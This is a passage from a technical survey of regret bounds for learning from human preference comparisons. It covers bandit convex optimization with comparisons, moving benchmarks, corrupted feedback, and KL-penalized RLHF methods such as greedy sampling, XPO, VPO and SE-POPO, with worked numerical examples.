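When losses change, the best point may differ from round to round. The usual benchmark is the fixed point with the lowest total loss over all T rounds, which is known only in hindsight.

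The best fixed point can be a weak benchmark when utilities change. Suppose w lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is −w in the first half of the rounds and w in the second half. Every fixed point then has a total loss of zero, so a learner that stays at 0 has no regret. Yet a learner that switched from 1 to −1 halfway would have a loss lower by 1 in every round.

A stronger benchmark can be a different point in each round, but its movement has to be limited. If the loss is w or −w at random in each round, a benchmark that is always at the better end of [−1, 1] beats any learner by 1 per round on average. The bounds therefore depend on the path length P, the total distance the benchmark moves. In the example with one switch, P is 2.

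### Linear utilities and the role of the edge

In *Dueling in the Dark*, a 2024 workshop paper, Saha and colleagues study adversarial utilities that are linear in d parameters. They give an efficient mirror descent method for preference feedback with regret Õ(d√T), which they describe as optimal. With B comparisons per round, the bound becomes

Õ( d√T / √min(B, d) ).

For d = 10 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 with one comparison per round and about 316 with ten. Using more than ten comparisons per round does not reduce it further. With B comparisons per round, for B up to ten, the average regret per round is d/√(BT), so for a given d it depends only on the total number of comparisons, BT.

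A √T rate for linear losses is hard to reach because the best point lies on the edge of the allowed set, where a learner has little room to explore. *Competing in the Dark* (Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin, 2008) showed how mirror descent with a suitable distance can solve this problem for a learner that plays one point per round and sees the numerical loss at that point.

Earlier methods sampled a point on a sphere around w. If the sphere has radius r, the gradient estimate has a length of order 1/r. A learner that stays at least r from the edge, with step size η, has regret of order

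1/η + ηT/r² + rT.

The middle term comes from noise and the last from staying away from the edge. The best choice is r = T^(−1/4) and η = T^(−3/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4).

Abernethy and colleagues replace the sphere with an ellipsoid whose shape comes from a self-concordant barrier. This is a function that rises to infinity at the edge and whose curvature changes in a controlled way. On the interval from −1 to 1, one such barrier is

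R(x) = −log(1 − x) − log(1 + x).

Its second derivative is 2 at x = 0 and about 100 at x = 0.9. The learner tries points whose distance from x is one over the square root of the second derivative. These are ±0.71 when x = 0, and 0.8001 or 0.9999 when x = 0.9. The points are always inside the set, however close x is to the edge.

In d dimensions, each round runs as follows:

1. Compute the principal axes of the ellipsoid at the current point x, and pick one of them and a direction along it at random.
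2. Play the point where that axis meets the ellipsoid's surface, and observe the loss.
3. Multiply the loss by d, divide it by the length of the half-axis, and use the result as a gradient estimate in the chosen direction.
4. Move to the point that minimizes η times the total estimated loss so far plus R.

Near the edge the estimates are still large. But R is also strongly curved there, so a large estimate moves x only a short way. Measured in the barrier's own geometry, every estimate has length at most d, and the noise no longer depends on the distance to the edge. The regret is at most

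16d√(ϑT log T)

plus a smaller term, where ϑ describes the barrier and losses lie between −1 and 1. For a ball, ϑ can be 1, and with d = 10 the bound drops below the trivial bound of 2 per round after about 70,000 rounds. One Newton-type step per round is enough for the update in step 4, so the method is efficient.

The barrier can make the regret bound grow faster with d. For a hypercube, the best known ϑ is of order d. *Towards Minimax Policies for Online Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* reports that this raises the bound to d^1.5 √(T log T), while another method achieves d√T.

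### A reduction to ordinary gradient methods

Lu and colleagues allow any convex losses whose slope never exceeds G. Their learner compares w + δu with w − δu for a random direction u and turns the answer into a gradient estimate g, as in the previous section. It then passes g to an ordinary gradient method, which treats it as a true gradient. Their regret is in utility and averages the two options shown. Theorem 1 states that

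regret ≤ (regret of the gradient method on the estimates) + bδT,

with b = G(D + 1) + (2d/(d + 1)) · MG²D/γ.

Here D is the diameter of the allowed set, and γ and M again describe the link's slope at zero and its curvature.

The term bδT arises because the learner shows points at a distance δ from w, it must keep w at least δ from the edge, and the curvature of the link biases the estimate. Each of these adds at most a constant times δ to the regret per round.

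The estimate g depends on the answer the person has just given, so the gradient method's own guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of gradients. Ordinary gradient descent has such a guarantee. Its regret is at most 1.5D√T times the length of the gradients, which is d/δ for the sigmoid. The total is therefore at most

1.5Dd√T/δ + bδT.

As in Yue and Joachims' bound, the two terms balance when δ shrinks as T^(−1/4). With δ = √(1.5Dd/b) · T^(−1/4), the bound becomes

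2√(1.5Ddb) · T^(3/4).

For ten parameters in a ball of radius 1 and slopes of at most 1, b is about 4.4 and the bound is about 23T^(3/4). The bound per round drops below the trivial value of 2 after about 17,500 rounds, much sooner than most of the bounds for estimated utilities. It then falls slowly, reaching 0.73 after a million rounds.

The exponent 3/4 may not be necessary. The general lower bound is of order √T. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Fokkema and colleagues that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for changing convex losses when the learner sees numerical values. The method's estimates need more information than a single comparison provides.

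### Following a moving benchmark

The same run of gradient descent also has regret of order T^(3/4) within any block of consecutive rounds, compared with the best fixed point for that block. This bound is useful only for long blocks, because its noise term doesn't shrink with the block's length. In the example with a million rounds, it is below the trivial bound only for blocks of more than about 220,000 rounds.

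For a benchmark that moves, the right step size depends on how far it moves. Large steps follow a moving target, and small steps average out more noise. The learner doesn't know P in advance, so Lu and colleagues run several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes, each twice the one before. The learner weights the copies by their estimated losses so far and compares two points on either side of their weighted average. One answer updates every copy. For a million rounds, 11 copies are enough. The regret is of order

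T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D).

If the benchmark crosses the whole set 15 times, the bound is four times as large as for a fixed benchmark. The bound stays sublinear in T as long as P grows more slowly than √T.

The copies can have different step sizes but must share one δ, because a different δ would mean showing the person a different pair. The method therefore sets δ without using P. A learner that knew P could explore more widely, with δ of order (1 + P/D)^(1/4) · T^(−1/4). The same balancing would then replace the square root with a fourth root, so 15 crossings would only double the bound.

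### Faster rates for curved and smooth losses

When every loss is strongly convex with a known constant α, Lu and colleagues add (α/2)‖w − w_t‖² to the linear loss that the gradient method receives in round t. This term keeps the curvature that a linear estimate would lose. With steps that shrink as 1/(αt), noise adds regret of order (log T)/δ² instead of √T/δ. Choosing δ of order ((log T)/T)^(1/3) balances this regret against δT and gives total regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

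Smoothness also reduces the per-round regret from showing points at distance δ from order δ to order δ², as in Kumagai's analysis. For links like the sigmoid, the bias of the estimate is also of order δ². The learner removes the remaining regret of order δ near the edge of the domain by exploring on an ellipsoid defined by a barrier function. The total regret is then of order √T/δ + δ²T, up to logarithmic factors, and setting δ = T^(−1/6) again gives T^(2/3).

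If the losses are smooth and strongly convex, the ellipsoid also shrinks as curvature accumulates. The squared lengths of its axes are at most 1/(ηαt), so the total regret from exploration grows only as (log T)/η, even if δ stays constant. The gradient estimates grow as the ellipsoid shrinks, but the accumulated curvature shortens the steps enough to compensate. The regret falls to order √(T log T), which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

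| Losses | Benchmark | Regret, up to logarithms | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Fixed point | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Convex | Moving point | T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D) | 31,600 · √(1 + P/D) |
| Strongly convex | Fixed point | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth | Fixed point | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Fixed point | √T | 1,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, which depend on d. The versions for smooth losses also need more computation than gradient descent on a ball, which takes order d operations per round. They require a barrier for the allowed set and, in every round, the inverse square root of a d-by-d matrix.

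### Why linear losses still give T^(2/3)

A linear loss is as smooth as a loss can be, yet the general theorem gives it T^(2/3), while *Dueling in the Dark* gives Õ(d√T) for linear utilities. In Lu and colleagues' bound, the δ²T term has the factor

L + 2M₃G³D/γ,

where L is the smoothness constant of the losses and M₃ bounds the third derivative of the average answer. A linear loss has L = 0, so only the curvature of the link remains. If the link is also linear, M₃ is 0 and the whole term disappears. The learner can then keep δ constant, and the regret is of order √(T log T). The gap between the two rates for linear utilities therefore comes entirely from the curve of the sigmoid.

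For a linear loss, this curve never changes the direction of the average estimate. The loss has the same gradient c everywhere, so the average of g is c times a factor between 0 and 1. In one dimension it equals

tanh(δc)/δ.

With δ = 0.5, a slope of 10 appears as 2.0 and a slope of −1 as −0.92, so the steep slope shrinks much more.

If the utility is fixed, the best point is at least as good as w in every round, so each round's regret is zero or positive. If the estimates shrink each round's regret by at most a factor of five, the true total regret is therefore at most five times the estimated total, and the √T rate still holds.

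When utilities change, w may be worse than the benchmark in one round and better in the next. Suppose the slope is 10 in a random fifth of the rounds and −1 in the others. The true average slope is 1.2, so −1 is the best fixed point. But the average estimate is

0.2 × 2.0 − 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ −0.34,

and the learner moves toward 1. It ends up around w = 0.5, shows the points 0 and 1, and has regret of 1.8 per round. With δ = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.73 and the learner moves the right way. For any constant δ, however, an adversary can find slopes that mislead the learner a little, so δ has to shrink as T grows.

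Using two distances avoids most of this problem. The estimate at distance δ has a relative error of about δ²c²/3, and the estimate at 2δ has an error about four times as large. Taking four thirds of the first estimate minus one third of the second cancels the δ² error and leaves an error of order δ⁴. For a slope of c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the estimate at δ averages 9.24 and the combined estimate averages 9.78. The learner doesn't need two answers per round, because it can choose between the distances at random and reweight its estimates.

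For linear losses, the regret is then of order √T/δ + δ⁴T, and the best δ gives T^(3/5). With k distances, the exponent is 1/2 + 1/(4k + 2), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. The T^(2/3) rate is therefore a limitation of the single-distance estimator, and a sigmoid link doesn't rule out a rate near √T for changing linear utilities.

All of this requires answers that depend on the size of the utility gap. If the answers reveal only which point is better, the impossibility result for changing losses in *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha et al.) applies.

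### Corrupted answers

An unusual answer may be a mistake rather than a sign that tastes have changed. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true utility is fixed but that people misjudge it. In round t, the person behaves as if the utility difference were larger or smaller by c_t, and C is the sum of the absolute values of these errors. Regret is still measured against the true utility. If tastes change, the learner should instead do what people want now. The same sequence of answers can fit both accounts, so choosing a definition of regret partly depends on judging whether the answers reflect mistakes or changing tastes.

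This kind of corruption changes the probability of an answer, whereas the flipped labels that Di and colleagues study change the answer itself. It can model a person who is still discovering their own taste. If the error in round t is at most of order t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1, it fades over time and the total, C, is of order T^ρ. For ρ = 0.75, someone who misjudges gaps by 1 at first will misjudge them by 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, and C will be about 1,300.

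Even such fading errors are costly. Cheng and colleagues prove that for some problems every learner has regret of at least order

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if it knows ρ. The idea is easiest to see with one parameter. Let the utility be θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β and a lies between −β and β. An error of at most 2β² can cancel the part of the utility difference that depends on θ, so that the answers are the same for both values. The learner then loses at least β²/2 per round for one of them. If β² is of order T^(ρ−1), the error stays within its limit and the total regret is of order T^ρ.

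Cheng and colleagues also show that gradient methods tolerate errors without knowing C. For Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent with an exploration distance of order T^(−a), the regret in preference probability is of order

√d · (T^(1−a) + T^a · C), for a between 0 and 1/4.

An error shifts the gradient estimate by an amount proportional to |c_t|/δ. Comparing points farther apart makes the true difference larger relative to the error, but increases regret when the answers are accurate. For the person above, the standard choice a = 1/4 gives no useful guarantee, because the bound grows as T^(1/4) · T^(3/4) = T. With a = 0.1, the two terms in brackets are about 4,000 and 3,300 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Without errors, the second term would be 0, but the first would still be about 4,000, compared with about 1,000 for the standard choice.

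For strongly concave utilities, Kumagai's method has a better tradeoff. With one setting of the step size, its regret is of order d√T when the answers are accurate, and it stays sublinear as long as C grows more slowly than T^(3/4).

The tradeoff also shows that the T^(3/4) rate of the standard method is tight. If the method always tried bad options far fewer than T^(3/4) times, an adversary could hide the best option by corrupting only those rounds, and regret would grow in proportion to T. The upper bound rules this out for such a small C. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the standard method has regret of at least order T^(3/4) on some problem with a linear utility. This lower bound applies only to Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent with that setting, so other algorithms can still do better.

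### Convexity, link slope and dimension

Language models violate the convexity assumption. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so the original and swapped weights have the same loss. The midpoint between them usually has a higher loss, but a convex loss would be no higher there than at the two endpoints.

The gradient estimate doesn't need convexity, so the learner's steps still go downhill on average. The proof fails later, where it bounds the shortfall of w by the slope at w times the distance to the best point. Consider the earlier policy with average utility σ(w), where w is between −10 and 10. At w = −10, the slope times the distance is about 0.0009, but the shortfall is almost 1. Because the slope is so small, gradient descent can stay near −10 for a very long time.

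Treating the probabilities of the responses as the parameters restores convexity, because average utility is linear in them. This works for a short list of responses, but covering all possible texts would take an astronomical number of parameters. A language model's weights are useful because they avoid the need for such a list.

The theorems also assume that the learner knows the link's slope at zero. For general convex losses, a wrong value only changes the step size. For strongly convex losses, if the assumed slope is too high, the estimated gradients are too short for the curvature that the method adds, and the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming too low a slope worsens the regret bound by only a constant factor.

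The problem is worse if the slope differs between people. Suppose 60 percent of users want a setting to be higher and 40 percent want it lower, all equally strongly, but the smaller group's answers have twice the slope. The smaller group's contribution to the average update is then 0.8, against 0.6 for the larger group, so the learner moves toward what the minority wants.

Even with convex losses and a known slope, the number of parameters would be a problem. The lower bound for linear utilities on a ball is of order d√T, so regret per round can't fall much faster than d/√T. Ignoring constants, this ratio falls to 1 after d² comparisons, which is about 17 million for 4,096 parameters and 6 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion. With the roughly 30,000 instances of human feedback used to train InstructGPT, the ratio would be 1 for a model with about 170 parameters.

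## Regret bounds for language models with a KL penalty

Developers usually add a KL penalty when they train a language model, so regret is measured against the policy that best balances high utility with closeness to the starting model. This regret can grow like log T instead of √T, sometimes without any deliberate exploration, but the constants in these bounds can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

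### The penalized objective and its solution

Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalized value of a policy π is

J(π) = (average utility of π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over prompts x and over responses a drawn from π. The penalty weight is 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that the best weight for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02, which corresponds to an η of about 50 to 100.

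The policy with the highest penalized value has the form that Foster and colleagues use, here for any utility u:

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(η u(x, a)) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the average of exp(ηu) under π_ref, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting policy is called a Gibbs policy, and its penalized value for a prompt x is (1/η) log Z(x).

Suppose the reference policy gives a good response of utility 1 with probability 0.1 and a poor response of utility 0 otherwise. With η = 5, the good response gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, so π* gives it 94 percent of the time. The penalized value of π* is 0.551. A policy that always gave the good response would have a penalized value of 0.539, because the extra penalty outweighs the extra utility.

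Penalized regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over the rounds, where π_t is the learner's policy in round t. A learner can have zero penalized regret and still lose utility. In the example, π* gives the poor response 5.7 percent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, its utility regret relative to always giving the good response is about 570, but its penalized regret is zero.

### Why the regret can grow like log T

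Suppose the learner estimates the utilities as û and plays the Gibbs policy for that estimate. Its penalized regret in that round is KL(π_t ‖ π*)/η, averaged over prompts. For small estimation errors e(a) = û(a) − u(a), this is approximately

(η/2) · (variance of e(a) over responses drawn from the policy).

The loss is quadratic because J is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the policy has no first-order effect. Comparisons can't reveal a reward error that is the same for every response, but such an error doesn't affect the loss.

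For example, suppose two responses have equal utilities and reference probabilities, and η is 5. If the learner overestimates one response's utility by 0.1, it chooses that response 62 percent of the time, with a penalized regret of 0.0061. If it overestimates the utility by 0.05, the regret is 0.0016, about a quarter as much. Without a penalty, the learner would always choose the response that looks best. An error of 0.1 could then make it choose a response that is worse by almost 0.1, so halving the error would only halve the possible loss.

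After t comparisons, a typical estimation error is about 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, these errors add up to about 200, while their squares add up to about 10. For linear utility, the elliptical potential lemma likewise bounds the sum of squared uncertainties by order d log T. With a KL penalty, the proof can use this bound directly, without the Cauchy–Schwarz step that leads to √T.

### Why the √T lower bounds still hold

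The √T lower bound for ordinary regret uses two options whose utilities differ by 1/√T. A learner that ignores all answers and chooses each option half the time has ordinary regret of √T/2, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. If the reference policy also chooses each half the time, the same learner has total penalized regret of only about η/8, or 0.6 for η = 5, because the utilities are so close that π* chooses the better option only slightly more than half the time.

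The √T rate returns when the penalty becomes weak enough for π* to approach the best response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, then

ordinary regret ≤ penalized regret + T · log(1/p)/η.

Suppose penalized regret is at most ηd, up to logarithmic factors. Setting η to √(T log(1/p)/d) then balances the two terms and gives ordinary regret of order √(dT log(1/p)). If the penalized bound instead contains the factor e^(2η), η can grow only like log T, and the bound on ordinary regret is of order T/log T. This bound is sublinear, but dividing it by T shows that the bound on regret per round shrinks only like 1/log T.

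### Logarithmic regret with an exploration bonus

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic bound for this online problem that does not require the reference policy to cover the responses well. Their learner receives a noisy numerical rating of one response per round. The algorithm, KL-UCB, works as follows:

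1. Fit û to all past ratings by least squares.
2. Add a bonus b(x, a) that is large for responses whose utility is still uncertain.
3. Draw the next response from the Gibbs policy for û + b.

The uncertainty w about a new response is the largest ratio that any two candidate utility functions produce. The ratio is their disagreement about the response, divided by the square root of the sum of a small constant and their total squared disagreement on past data. The eluder dimension d_E is the largest possible sum of min(1, w²) over T rounds. This definition accounts for the size of each surprise, whereas the one behind the earlier multi-step bounds only counted surprises. For linear utility with d features, d_E is about d log T.

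With N candidate functions and an allowed chance of failure δ, the regret is of order

η · d_E · log(NT/δ).

For linear utility, both d_E and log N contain a factor of d log T, so the bound is about ηd²(log T)². Earlier proofs for the same objective only gave bounds of order √T because they dropped a term containing the penalty's effect, which left a sum of bonuses instead of a sum of squared bonuses.

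The bonus also keeps the constant small. A learner that underestimates a good response rarely draws it and may take a long time to notice the mistake. With the bonus, the estimate is very likely to be too high for every response, so the learner draws the responses whose errors matter. Zhao and colleagues can therefore measure the squared errors under the learner's own policy, without an exponential factor in η.

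The paper extends the method to multi-step tasks by replacing the optimal policy with the learner's policy one step at a time, which adds a factor of H². It proves its theorems only for numerical ratings and remarks that the results extend to comparisons.

### Greedy sampling

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner does not need the bonus. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The learner then fits û by maximum likelihood and uses the Gibbs policy for û in the next round. "Greedy" means that the learner uses û without adjusting it, but its policy still chooses responses at random.

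This randomness provides the exploration. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, every Gibbs policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. With η = 5, every response keeps at least about 1/148 of its reference probability. A bandit algorithm that always shows the option with the highest estimated utility has no such floor, so one unlucky early result can make it abandon the best option.

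For the sigmoid model, Wu and colleagues state the bound as e^η · d_E · log(NT/δ), up to a constant, and focus on how it grows with T. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) retraced the proof in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* and found that the full dependence on the penalty is ηe^(2η).

This regret counts only the learned policy's response, although the person also sees one from the reference policy. In the example with η = 5, the reference policy has a penalized value of 0.1, which is 0.451 below the best. If regret averaged the losses of both responses, the reference policy would add about 0.226 per round, or about 2,260 over 10,000 rounds, so the total would grow in proportion to T.

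A learner can avoid this by drawing both responses from its current policy, as in the version that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyzes. The argument for penalized regret should still work, because past comparisons between pairs from the learner's own policies bound the variance of the estimation errors under those policies, and the variance under any other Gibbs policy is at most e^(2η) times as large.

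### Removing the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension d_E can be large even when log N is small, where N is the number of candidate functions. Suppose one of a million responses has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. There are a million candidate functions, so log N is about 14, but d_E is about a million because the utilities of the responses already tried may not determine the utility of the next one.

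Wang and colleagues prove that greedy sampling under the sigmoid model has penalized regret of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ),

with no eluder dimension. The proof has three steps, which are easiest to see for numerical ratings. The regret in round t is at most η times the average squared error of û under some Gibbs policy between the learner's and the optimal one. A standard bound on regression error then shows that the average squared error under the learner's past policies is of order log(NT/δ)/t. The intermediate policy makes any response at most e^(2η) times as likely as a past policy did, so switching between them costs at most this factor. Adding up 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

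In the example with a million responses, the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the good one. If the reference policy gives all responses equal probability and η is 5, even π* gives the good response only about 0.015 percent of the time. Missing it causes little penalized regret because the KL penalty keeps π* so close to the reference policy.

Both papers also cover general preferences, which may not come from utilities. The benchmark is then the equilibrium of a penalized game between two policies. For divergences other than KL, Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues prove that greedy sampling has polylogarithmic regret with any strongly convex penalty, assuming a bilinear preference model and a condition on feature coverage.

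### What happens as the penalty weakens

The factor e^(2η) grows quickly. The middle column below uses the earlier example, where the reference policy gives the good response 10 percent of the time.

| η | Chance of the good response under π* | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 490 million |
| 50 | Almost 1 | 3 × 10^43 |

The factor of 22,000 at η = 5 comes from the KL penalty, with a utility range of 1. It matches κ, which comes from the sigmoid, for a utility range of 10 only because both are about e^10. For a utility range of R, ηR replaces η in the exponent, and the sigmoid adds its own factor.

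The proof for numerical ratings gives explicit constants. With 1,000 candidate functions and a 5 percent chance of failure, the regret bound falls below 1 per round after about 360,000 rounds if η is 1, and after about 16 billion if η is 5.

Wang and colleagues also analyze a learner with an exploration bonus for the sigmoid model. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most the smaller of

ηd_E and √(d_E T).

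For d_E = 1,000 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms, the greedy learner has the lowest bound when η is below about 2. Between 2 and 32, the learner with the bonus has the better bound, which is ηd_E. Above 32, the bound stays at √(d_E T), or about 31,600, the same as with no penalty. Logarithmic regret therefore requires a penalty that stays fixed, or weakens slowly, as T grows.

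Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that learners without deliberate exploration can indeed pay an exponential price. Their example has two responses and a reference policy that almost never gives the better one. If η is above about 11.5, a standard greedy method (Online DPO) can, with constant probability, stay at least 1/8 below the best penalized value for

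½ · e^(η/8)

rounds. That is about 260 rounds for η = 50 and about 134,000 for η = 100. The learner never sees the better response, so it has no reason to change its policy.

This lower limit is far below the e^(2η) in the upper bound. For η = 50, the theory leaves open whether greedy sampling needs hundreds of comparisons or more than 10^43 in the worst case. A reference policy that gives a good response 1 percent of the time is much easier to improve than the one in this example, because about a hundred samples will usually include a good response.

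### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

A learner may identify the best response long before it learns the right probabilities for the others. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* therefore measures "temperature-zero" regret, the utility lost by always using the response with the highest û. Greedy sampling keeps the expected total of this regret below a constant, however long learning continues.

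The theorem assumes that the candidate class is compact and contains the true utility function, and that the learner finds the exact maximum likelihood fit in every round. It also assumes that, for every function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Any candidate that picks a wrong response then predicts people's choices measurably worse than the true function does. The chance that such a candidate still fits best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

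The margin condition rules out many standard models. If θ can vary continuously from values that favor response A to values that favor response B, some value in between makes the two responses tie, and the margin there is zero. A ball of possible θ values therefore usually violates the condition, but a finite list of well-separated candidates can satisfy it. The condition also excludes the nearly equal options used to prove the √T lower bound.

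The bound for pairwise comparisons can still have an enormous constant. If centered utilities lie between −B and B, it contains the factor e^(8ηB), which is about 3,000 for η = B = 1 and more than 10^17 for η = 5 and B = 1. The regret also doesn't count the responses people see during learning, which the learner draws at random from its Gibbs policy. If η is fixed, those responses can keep losing utility indefinitely.

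### Exploration through the training loss

The alternative to greedy sampling is to explore deliberately, but computing a bonus for every possible text is impractical. Two methods from 2024 instead add one term to the policy's training loss. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model.

DPO uses the formula for π* in reverse. For any policy π, define

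r_π(x, a) = (1/η) · log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ).

If π is the Gibbs policy for some utility function, r_π equals that function up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons, so the learner can substitute r_π into the likelihood of the sigmoid model. With a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other, the DPO loss is

− Σ log σ( r_π(x, a⁺) − r_π(x, a⁻) ).

Online DPO collects comparisons between responses from the current policy and minimizes this loss again after each batch. With an exact fit over the same candidates, online DPO is the same as greedy sampling with both responses drawn from the current policy.

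Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. It then minimizes

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ã_i | x_i),

where ã_i is the reference response from round i and α sets the amount of exploration. The new term favors policies that make past reference responses less likely, which moves probability to other responses.

The example with η = 5 shows why this is a form of optimism. Suppose the learner has seen only the poor response. The data are then equally consistent with two beliefs, that the other response is just as poor or that it has utility 1. The first belief leads to the reference policy, which gives the poor response 90 percent of the time, and the second leads to a policy that gives it 5.7 percent of the time. The new term gives the second policy an advantage of log(0.90/0.057), or about 2.76, for every poor reference response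 in the data. This equals η times the penalized value of 0.551 expected under the second belief. The learner therefore tries the other response, and if it is poor, the DPO loss corrects the belief.

After T rounds, the best policy that XPO has found falls short in penalized value by at most order

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · (log T)² / T ).

Here R is the range of utilities, V bounds the size of r_π, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The coverability coefficient C_cov is small if one sampling distribution could cover all candidate policies' responses reasonably well. It is at most 2 in the example with two responses, where Online DPO can fail for exponentially many rounds.

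The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, so the penalized regret of the learned policies is of order √T. The bound has no factor of e^η, but it contains a factor of e^(2R), which is 7.4 for R = 1 and 490 million for R = 10. Xie and colleagues attribute the e^(2R) factor to the sigmoid model and note that all earlier guarantees of this kind also have it.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduce a similar method, VPO. It chooses the utility function u that maximizes

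(log-likelihood of the comparisons) + α · (best penalized value under u, minus the average utility of a calibration policy).

A calibration policy is a fixed baseline policy. Without it, adding a constant to every utility would raise the second term without changing the fit. Putting a minus sign before α makes the learner pessimistic, which is useful when it has only a fixed dataset. The learner can train the policy directly, as in DPO, instead of fitting u first. Xie and colleagues note that VPO's guarantee covers linear utility and depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

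### When optimism leads to the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan prove that optimistic methods can still explore badly if they compare the wrong pairs of responses. Their first example has three responses, with utilities 1, 0 and 0, that are equally likely under the reference policy. VPO draws both responses in each pair from its current policy. If the first pair doesn't include the best response, the comparison gives no information about how the two poor responses compare with the best one.

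The calibration policy in the example gives the best response more than half the time. Under optimism, the learner then assumes that the two poor responses are much better than this baseline and shows them almost exclusively. It keeps comparing them with each other, which reveals nothing about the best response. With probability of at least 16 percent, the penalized shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for

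½ · e^(ηR)

rounds, where R is now the largest utility the learner allows. For η = 50 and R = 1, that is more than 10^21 rounds. The result depends on the calibration policy, however. If the developer used the uniform reference policy for calibration, this proof would not apply.

Drawing the second response from the calibration policy, as XPO does with the reference policy, fixes this problem but creates another. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy almost always gives a response of utility 0, while two rare responses have utilities R and R − 2. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. If the rare responses are rare enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner's regret is at least 0.01 per round for up to ½ · e^R rounds, or about 11,000 rounds for R = 10.

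A loss of 0.01 per round adds up to only 110 over 11,000 rounds, about the same as √T. The actual shortfall in this example is much larger, close to 1 per round, because with a weak penalty the learner chooses each of the two rare responses about half the time.

### Removing the exponential dependence on the utility range

Chen and colleagues address the same weakness with SE-POPO, which changes both the exploration term and the second response. A fixed "sampler" policy supplies the second response, and the exploration term is the predicted probability that the new policy beats the sampler. This probability can't exceed 1, however large the utilities are. For T comparisons against one sampler, the regret in win probability is of order √(dT), plus a penalty term that disappears if η is large enough.

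To turn win probability into utility, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than the sampler's response, its shortfall in utility is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. This requires a good sampler, and the reference policy may be worse than the best policy by as much as R. The algorithm therefore improves the sampler in stages:

1. Use the reference policy as the first sampler.
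2. Learn a policy that beats the sampler nearly as often as the best policy would.
3. Make that policy the new sampler and repeat, for about R stages in total.

If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. The new policy must then also beat the sampler far more than half the time, so its utility is higher than the sampler's by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the sampler is good enough for the conversion to work.

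To find a policy within ε of the best, SE-POPO needs of order

d · R⁷ · log N / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For R = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, R⁷/ε² is 10⁹. The corresponding factor for XPO is about 10^22, because its e^(2R) is squared when a bound on the shortfall becomes a number of comparisons. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of each pair, and an appendix extends it to more general classes.

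Li and Yan solve the problem for a short list of A responses without prompts. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, which it uses for calibration. As the policies improve, so do the responses being compared. As with PR-LSVI, counting both responses barely changes the total regret, because the two policies are consecutive.

The penalized regret grows as

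T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

with factors that are polynomial in A, R and log T. The exponent is 2/3 for η = 1 and about 0.505 for η = 50. The proof assumes that the reference policy isn't too strongly biased against the responses people prefer. If it can make a clearly worse response up to m times as likely as a better one, the bound grows as m^(1/η), so a weak penalty also limits the damage from a poor reference policy.

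Without any penalty, the bound on ordinary regret is of order

(A^1.5 R^1.5 + A²R) · √T,

up to logarithmic factors. For A = R = 10, this is about 2,000√T. Unlike most of the single-step bounds for linear utility, it has no power of κ even in the smaller terms.

### Comparing the bounds

The rates alone are misleading because the bounds count different losses.

| Method | Loss counted | Growth | Exponential factor |
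|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB, numerical ratings | Penalized, learned policy | (log T)² for linear utility | None |
| Greedy sampling | Penalized, learned policy | (log T)² | e^(2η) |
| Greedy sampling with a margin | Utility of the top-ranked response | Bounded | e^(8ηB) |
| XPO | Penalized, learned policy | √T | e^(2R) |
| SE-POPO | Utility of the final policy | 1/ε² comparisons | None |
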